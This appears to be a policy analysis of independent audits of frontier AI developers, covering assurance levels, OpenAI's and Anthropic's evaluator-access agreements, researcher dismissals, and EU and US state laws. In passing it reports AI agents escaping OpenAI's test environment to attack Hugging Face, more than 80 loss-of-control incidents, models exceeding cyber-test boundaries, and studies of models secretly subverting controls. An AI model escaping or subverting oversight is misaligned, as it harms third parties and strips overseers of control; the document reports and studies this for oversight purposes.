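Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much its readers must still take on trust. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4.

| Level | Access | Confidence | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company supplies about a particular system | Conclusions about that system, if the company's information is accurate | All frontier AI, as a baseline |
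| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering the company as a whole | Conclusions about company-level risk, with less reliance on the company's statements | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions left untested | Nobody yet; not feasible |
| AAL-4 | As for AAL-3, with continuous verification | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody yet; not feasible |

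For the biological-weapons commitment in the first section, an assessor at AAL-1 would test the chatbot's safeguards and read the developer's account of its volunteer trial. At AAL-2, the assessor would also get the raw trial data and the minutes of the release decision, interview the people involved, and ask whether employees use a copy of the model without filters. If the developer had hidden a second trial with worse results, an AAL-2 audit might find it by luck. The assessor could say with confidence that no such trial existed only at AAL-4.

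In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice in AI. Their recommendation is therefore modest. They ask most developers to match the best existing assessments and leading developers to go one step further.

Under the proposal, auditors would assess the whole organisation, because risk comes from how its digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact. The proposal calls judging the whole by testing one part an "abstraction error". A model can also do harm without any customer using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the weakness that let them out. For the same reason, the proposal covers information security and how a company makes safety decisions.

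An audit at any level can become misleading within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach conditions to their findings and withdraw a finding automatically when its conditions no longer hold. In practice, the assessor and the developer would list the changes that invalidate a finding, such as a new model version or a weaker filter, and the developer would have to report any that occur.

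### How developers describe their practice

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives developers much more control. It describes what the Forum's member companies do or have considered doing, and does not claim to set a standard. Developers decide when and how deeply to engage outsiders, based on their own judgement of "the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Assessors get only the minimum information necessary, and must first show that they can protect it.

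The Forum separates three kinds of work. In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's assessment by repeating tests, examining the methods, or reviewing the reasoning that led from the results to the decision. In robustness work, the outsider uses their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, outside experts add skills or staff the developer lacks. Supplementation may improve safety as much as the other two, but it gives the public no independent check, because the experts are effectively part of the developer's team.

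Like the Forum, Brundage and colleagues want access to be secure and proportionate to the audit's scope, and the Forum accepts that a reviewer of a safety argument needs the decision criteria and the supporting evidence. They disagree mainly about who decides how much access is enough. A Forum member can match the depth of a review to its own view of the risk, much as Anthropic's policy lets the company decide whether a review is compulsory. The Forum's approach costs less and exposes fewer secrets, which is a fair reason to use it for a model far from any dangerous threshold.

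OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations conducted on frontier models, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) used much the same definition six months later. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what such an assessment could involve. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR deserves credit for saying so at the top of the post, but readers still can't tell what the post would have contained without the approval.

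Assessors with generous access to a model may still be unable to properly test the configuration that users will get. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. An agreement on access to systems should therefore cover the final configuration and allow enough time to retest it after late changes.

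### Assessors inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI tried a closer arrangement, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Under the terms described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. They could have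 checked if the agreement had included a return visit.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was under even more time pressure. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

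RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises reporting by Reuters, says OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. This is reassuring up to a point, but most readers take their impression of a long report from its emphasis, so a right to correct errors shouldn't include changing the emphasis.

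On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and linked them to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary pact on outside assessment it had signed in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's post as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms of the individual agreements are narrower. The table below draws mainly on posts by OpenAI and Apollo Research quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

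| Assessor | What it examines | What it sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
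| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, records of the model's actions in training and tests, monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved staff | Findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
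| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training, to monitor and debug them | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or about 500 person-days if all work full time. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A developer would need these claims in a safety case, and Apollo can test them itself.

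OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it may redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects what readers can judge. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

Apollo's conversations with staff come with tighter conditions. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and it restricts Apollo little when Apollo can read a log of what happened. It is much more restrictive for matters that leave no log, such as whether a manager discouraged staff from raising an objection. OpenAI can also withhold information to protect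 security or intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

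Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, also objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams. A developer has to know who is entering its offices, so a background check is reasonable. But with an unrestricted right of approval, a developer could keep out a known critic, so the agreement should limit refusals to security grounds and let the assessor disclose any refusals.

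thezvi is at least as worried about the scope as about the access, since none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Their work would not settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example. The closest to such a check is a follow-on assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and cover how test results inform release decisions. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second METR assessment, on monitoring, still depends on agreement about its scope.

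An assessment can be deep but narrow, and a single assurance level would hide this. Apollo may see more about its four claims than most AAL-1 auditors see about any claim, yet learn little about the rest of the company. Assessors who use the levels should therefore assign a separate level to each claim they examine.

OpenAI's agreements are clearly better than remote access to a model or six days of access in the middle of a crisis. But they let assessors see much less than an employee can, so the critics are right that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise.

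### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

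By 15 October Anthropic had settled on three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

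METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, and that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when a question really requires them.

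Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Within weeks, METR used this right to tell readers which evidence was missing from its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

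METR has better terms at Anthropic than any of the four assessors have at OpenAI, particularly in its contact with staff. They also come closest to what Brundage and colleagues want at AAL-2, because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is presumably that a bank can't choose its examiner or ask it to leave. (METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though METR says companies provide it with access and computing tokens.)

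The lower tiers give evaluators much weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter of the August report on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR did not offer a view on this subject in the spring, so the public depends on the evaluator with the fewest rights for an outside opinion on one of the gravest risks. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. It defends the approval requirement for new evaluators by saying that they are still learning how its models work. Giving Anthropic a right to comment would address that concern just as well without allowing it to block a report.

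Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to RBC-Ukraine, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, broad access to models, and protection for auditors from company retaliation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

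Assessors gain little from access to staff who are afraid to talk. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property,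 which he denies.

OpenAI said that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and described a "significant breach of trust". It also said that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns, according to statements collected by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company did not publicly explain what the researchers had shared or which rules they had broken.

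Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Both sides indicate that contact with outside organisations played some part, so the answer depends largely on what OpenAI's rules allowed and whether staff knew. Both accounts could be partly true if Korbak did his job as he understood it but his managers had a different view of what it allowed. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to bring in assessors, and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

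When OpenAI announced the November agreements, all three former employees saw them as a retreat from Altman's promise. The approved list tells employees whether they can make contact directly, but it also makes unplanned contact harder, and a worried employee who isn't on the list has to go through the company first.

Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees who saw them will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor. The agreement should therefore include the staff protections Homewood and colleagues recommend, such as private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may share. The developer should also agree to tell the assessor if it disciplines or removes anyone the assessor has interviewed, so the assessor can ask why.

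### The security cost of access

Developers have good reasons to be careful. According to the Reuters report in the Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. A stolen description of a safeguard could also help somebody defeat it. Outside testing can also go wrong without a leak. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models at two outside testing partners had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations. Such tests often use models with lowered safeguards, so the agreement should specify who secures the test environment and who can shut it down.

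An assessor that wants deep access has to put a lot of work into its own security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a company gives it a model that isn't public, METR assigns an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can generate or read that model's answers. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries that show on meeting-room screens, betting on prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge, and confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since outsiders can then work out the rest by elimination.

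METR also trains new staff with mock questioning, restricts logins to approved devices, monitors its systems for unusual activity, and has its security tested at least once a year. These measures helped it obtain a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security attestation. Type I covers the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time, while Type II also covers whether they worked over a period.

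The developer and assessor can then choose further protections for the most sensitive material, though each of them has a cost.

Logged reading records who opened which document and when. This discourages leaks and makes them easier to trace, but if the developer holds the log, it can also see what the assessor is investigating. It can see this too if the assessor works on the developer's laptops. An outside custodian could keep the log and open it only when someone suspects a leak.

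A supervised room, where assessors read documents on company devices and take nothing away, suits material such as model architecture. The METR–Redwood pilot used company escorts and devices. Supervision works poorly for interviews because few employees will criticise a decision in front of a company escort. It also slows the work, so the assessor should ask for more days.

Dividing duties among assessors limits how much any one of them knows. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. METR's team at Anthropic works behind a similar barrier, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material. The companies have also discussed a stricter rule that would bar evaluators working inside one developer from working at another at the same time. If that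 rule covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and comparisons across companies would become much harder. Restricting only individuals would provide most of the protection and still let METR assess both companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI system read information too sensitive to show anyone and summarize it for the auditors. These summaries may be unreliable, since the agents' analysis in the Hugging Face inquiry was often wrong or incomplete. A reviewer should at least be able to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

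Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass, deliberately or by accident. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a testing method in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also mentions a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. At that speed, protecting the test adds almost no time to an assessment, although somebody still has to set up the system and persuade both sides to trust it.

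## Assessments that laws require or allow

Developers could have refused to take part in any of the assessments described so far. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois limit that freedom somewhat, but they differ in who gets access to what. The EU's regulator can read a developer's full framework, and from 2028 a private auditor in Illinois will be able to. In California, outsiders can read only the published version unless the state obtains more by subpoena.

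California was the first American state to legislate in this area. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text of the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) borrow heavily from California's law.

The main duties in all three states fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The states define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack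 or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. The casualty threshold is far below the 10,000 deaths that Alaga and colleagues use, so a framework that uses their threshold could omit events that the states count as catastrophic.

| Question | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a framework exist? | Yes, for companies that sign the Code; others must comply in another way | Yes, and the developer must publish it | Yes, published and "in detail" | Yes, and the developer must publish it |
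| Who may see the full version? | The AI Office | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically; a state office may require developers to send in frameworks | The independent auditor |
| Who judges it? | The AI Office | The Attorney General, by suing | The Attorney General, by suing; the state office can write rules | The auditor every year; the Attorney General, by suing |
| Against what standard? | Whether the company adequately assesses and reduces systemic risk | Ten required topics, and the developer's own framework | The same ten topics, in detail, and the developer's own framework | The same as California; the auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" |
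| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| From when? | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 for both the framework and the audit |

### The European Union

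The AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't itself require them to have a safety framework. They can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

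A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must write a framework and justify the criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework or an update. The company only has to publish a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore see more than any American state can, though the public may see less in Europe than in California.

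Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Office can therefore enforce the AI Act against Meta, but not the Code's more specific commitments.

Under the Code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, including through a public call, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could excuse many companies while qualified evaluators are scarce. The requirement covers only the testing of models, so a company can meet it without anyone from outside checking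 whether it follows its framework.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, which is 200 times the most that New York or Illinois can seek for a repeated violation. Because these powers are new, there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them.

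### California and New York

The National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) reports that SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must describe how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, how test results influence release decisions, the use of outside assessors, security, internal governance, and risks from models used only internally. A developer must also follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

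No state body has to judge whether the framework is adequate. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors and, for each new model, how far they were involved. It could probably satisfy both of these requirements by describing very limited use of assessors. The law firm Akerman concluded that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its framework.

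New York's law is a little more demanding. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. In both states, developers send the government summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer chooses in California but the state must agree to in New York.

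The larger difference is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version of the act, signed on 27 March, gave this office the power to make rules. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If it does, it should specify the unredacted versions, because otherwise it could receive only documents that are already public.

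New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both became milder before they were final. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original New York bill would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted safety protocol. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. An analysis for the California Legislature lists changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal-use risk assessments from what companies must publish.

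### The annual audit in Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Much of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A company that first meets the size thresholds after the audit requirement starts has 90 days to comply.

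In this compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer published a framework on the ten topics, followed it, released the required reports on its models, and avoided misleading statements about them. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority, which readers can't judge from the public framework.

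Unlike an assessor who negotiates access with a developer, the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer can still require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. If it restricts them severely, the auditor should record this in the methods section that the act requires, so that readers know whether the auditor could keep copies of the evidence.

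The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result, though the developer still picks and pays the auditor. Auditors must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Little guidance exists for reviews of this kind, so auditors will have to adapt standards written for other subjects. Two competent firms could easily reach different conclusions about what counts as substantial compliance.

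State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the report, they still get it with redactions. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so it evidently expected that officials would sometimes obtain them. The developer therefore makes the first decision about how much of a report on its own conduct a regulator may read. The act doesn't give auditors the right, which METR has at Anthropic, to say publicly that a redaction is excessive, so they should ask for it in their contracts.

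The act also gives little protection to staff who want to speak to the auditor. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with the power to respond, but it doesn't list the auditor. An engineer who tells the auditor about a disabled monitor would have to rely on other laws or the terms of the audit for protection. After the dismissals at OpenAI, some engineers will probably say nothing.

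The act's timing also poses a difficulty, because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit. An auditor who started that January would have almost no record of compliance with Illinois law to examine. A review late in the year would be more useful, but the public might have to wait until 2029 for the first findings.

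### Punishing a company for breaking its own rules

All three states can fine a developer that fails to comply with the framework it wrote, so the developer writes much of the rule that the state enforces.

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until its safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts, while another promises to "apply safeguards it considers appropriate". Both then release a model whose safeguards stop 80%. The first developer has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though their models are equally well protected and the first told the public more. Even a clause that seems specific can be read in two ways, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

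A rough calculation shows how a company's lawyers might see it. Suppose the first developer thinks it has a one in five chance of missing its target in a given year, and that the state would prove half of such breaches. At the maximum fine for a first violation, the promise costs it on average

0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 a year

The vaguer promise is easy to keep because hardly any conduct would break it. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $100,000 fine is trivial, and so is the full $1 million if holding back a model would lose it $50 million in sales. The fine is therefore too small to make a company keep an expensive promise, and a company can avoid it easily and at no cost by making the vaguer one. A larger fine would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to make fewer of them.

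There is no good evidence yet of how much this has influenced frameworks. Anthropic and Meta both loosened important commitments in the months after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and vague wording was already common before then. Companies also have reasons unrelated to fines to be precise, since customers and investors may trust a specific promise more.

The usual answer is to set minimum content, which is the purpose of the ten topics. A developer that leaves out capability thresholds can still be fined, because failing to publish a compliant framework is itself a violation. This would help with existing frameworks that lack thresholds. It would also help where a breached threshold has no effect on release, as at xAI, because developers must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding on a release.

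But a developer can cover a topic and still commit to very little. The ten topics don't include the developer's risk tolerance, and none of the three laws sets a level for any threshold. The invented framework in the first section, which allowed nine times the risk its developer said it would accept, could meet every content requirement. A developer may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes a justification, but the laws don't require the justification to be good. The 30-day rule at least ensures that outsiders learn of material changes and can criticise the stated reasons for them.

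The ban on misleading statements adds some protection. A developer that describes a weak safeguard as a strong one could violate the ban even if it never broke its framework. But it has a defence if its statement was in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Vague statements are also hard to prove false.

New York seems best placed among the states to improve on this, because it requires developers to give details and its new office can write rules. The office could require developers to specify, for each commitment, the test, the result that triggers action, the action and the person responsible. A developer could still choose a poor threshold, but outsiders could see that it was poor, and an auditor could check whether the company kept to it.

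The EU goes further, because its regulator, the AI Office, can judge whether a company has reduced the risk adequately. A developer that writes "as appropriate" throughout its framework still has to satisfy the AI Office. In principle, this largely solves the problem of developers writing their own rules, but it gives the regulator the harder task of knowing enough about frontier models to contradict the companies that build them.

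Illinois's audits could make the problem worse. An auditor who checks a vague framework will find few deviations, and the public may take a clean report as praise. Requiring only "substantial" compliance helps a little, since a developer with precise commitments can pass despite a trivial lapse. It would help more if auditors reported untestable commitments as untestable rather than as compliant.

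### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, using two legal grounds that are much older and broader than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these grounds in the most detail.

California's first claim against OpenAI is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Los Angeles Times'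 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes the Attorney General's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

No court has ruled on these allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to International Business Times UK, the complaint says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents were not necessarily separate cyberattacks. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

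The state had good reason not to rely mainly on SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the July attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack is not known to have hurt anyone. There is also no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. The closest fit is a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause applies only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is at least arguable whether the clause covers agents that escaped during a hacking test.

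The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only a civil penalty when a developer breaks its framework. In this suit, the state is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the company's profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53, so the orders and the profits probably matter more than the penalties.

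The suit shows that a state can act without proving that a company broke its framework. A developer with no published framework, or with one that mostly says what it "may" do, could face the same two claims. Assessors should therefore save a developer's blog posts and other public statements as well as its framework, since a claim of deception can rest on any of them. But a state usually brings such a suit only after something has gone wrong, so it can't replace an assessment that finds the weakness beforehand. The suit may also lead companies to disclose less about their incidents, because the figure of 80 came from OpenAI's own disclosures to the state.

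In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, objected that the extra staff and technology would burden smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. The $500 million revenue threshold would exempt start-ups if it also applied to the new duties. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and there is no known amendment.

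### Bills and the White House accord

Two other California bills deal with assessors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' models, and a certified developer could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek assessment, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would create a public registry in which AI auditors must enrol, and a way to report misconduct. A registry would be a useful addition to a law like Illinois's, which lets the developer decide whether an auditor is qualified. Neither bill is known to have become law.

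Congress has not passed an audit requirement either. In November 2026, CNA reported that some legislators were proposing a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. As described, these audits would assess the models rather than whether a company follows its framework, so they wouldn't duplicate the Illinois audit. The Next Web described Congress in August as deadlocked, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expected a national law in early 2027 at the earliest.

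A federal law could also change what the states require. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from acting alone. Illinois would let developers comply with its act by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. California and New York have similar clauses only for incident reports. If Congress passed a law that covered only disclosure and did not preempt state laws, the Illinois audit requirement would therefore still apply.

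Until then, the main national arrangement is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and it includes companies headquartered in different states. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. OpenAI linked its November agreements with assessors to the accord, but those agreements don't cover whether OpenAI follows its safety framework.

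A signatory that ignored the accord would face no penalty under it. But if the company had publicly claimed to follow the accord, a state could try a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI. The California case may settle whether such a claim can succeed.

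## The people, skills and computing an assessment needs

EU law has allowed the AI Office to demand access to a model and test it since August 2026, and Illinois law will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028. Neither law will achieve much without evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, skills, computing, access and money to assess frameworks and the evidence behind them. How much of each an assessor needs depends heavily on the task.

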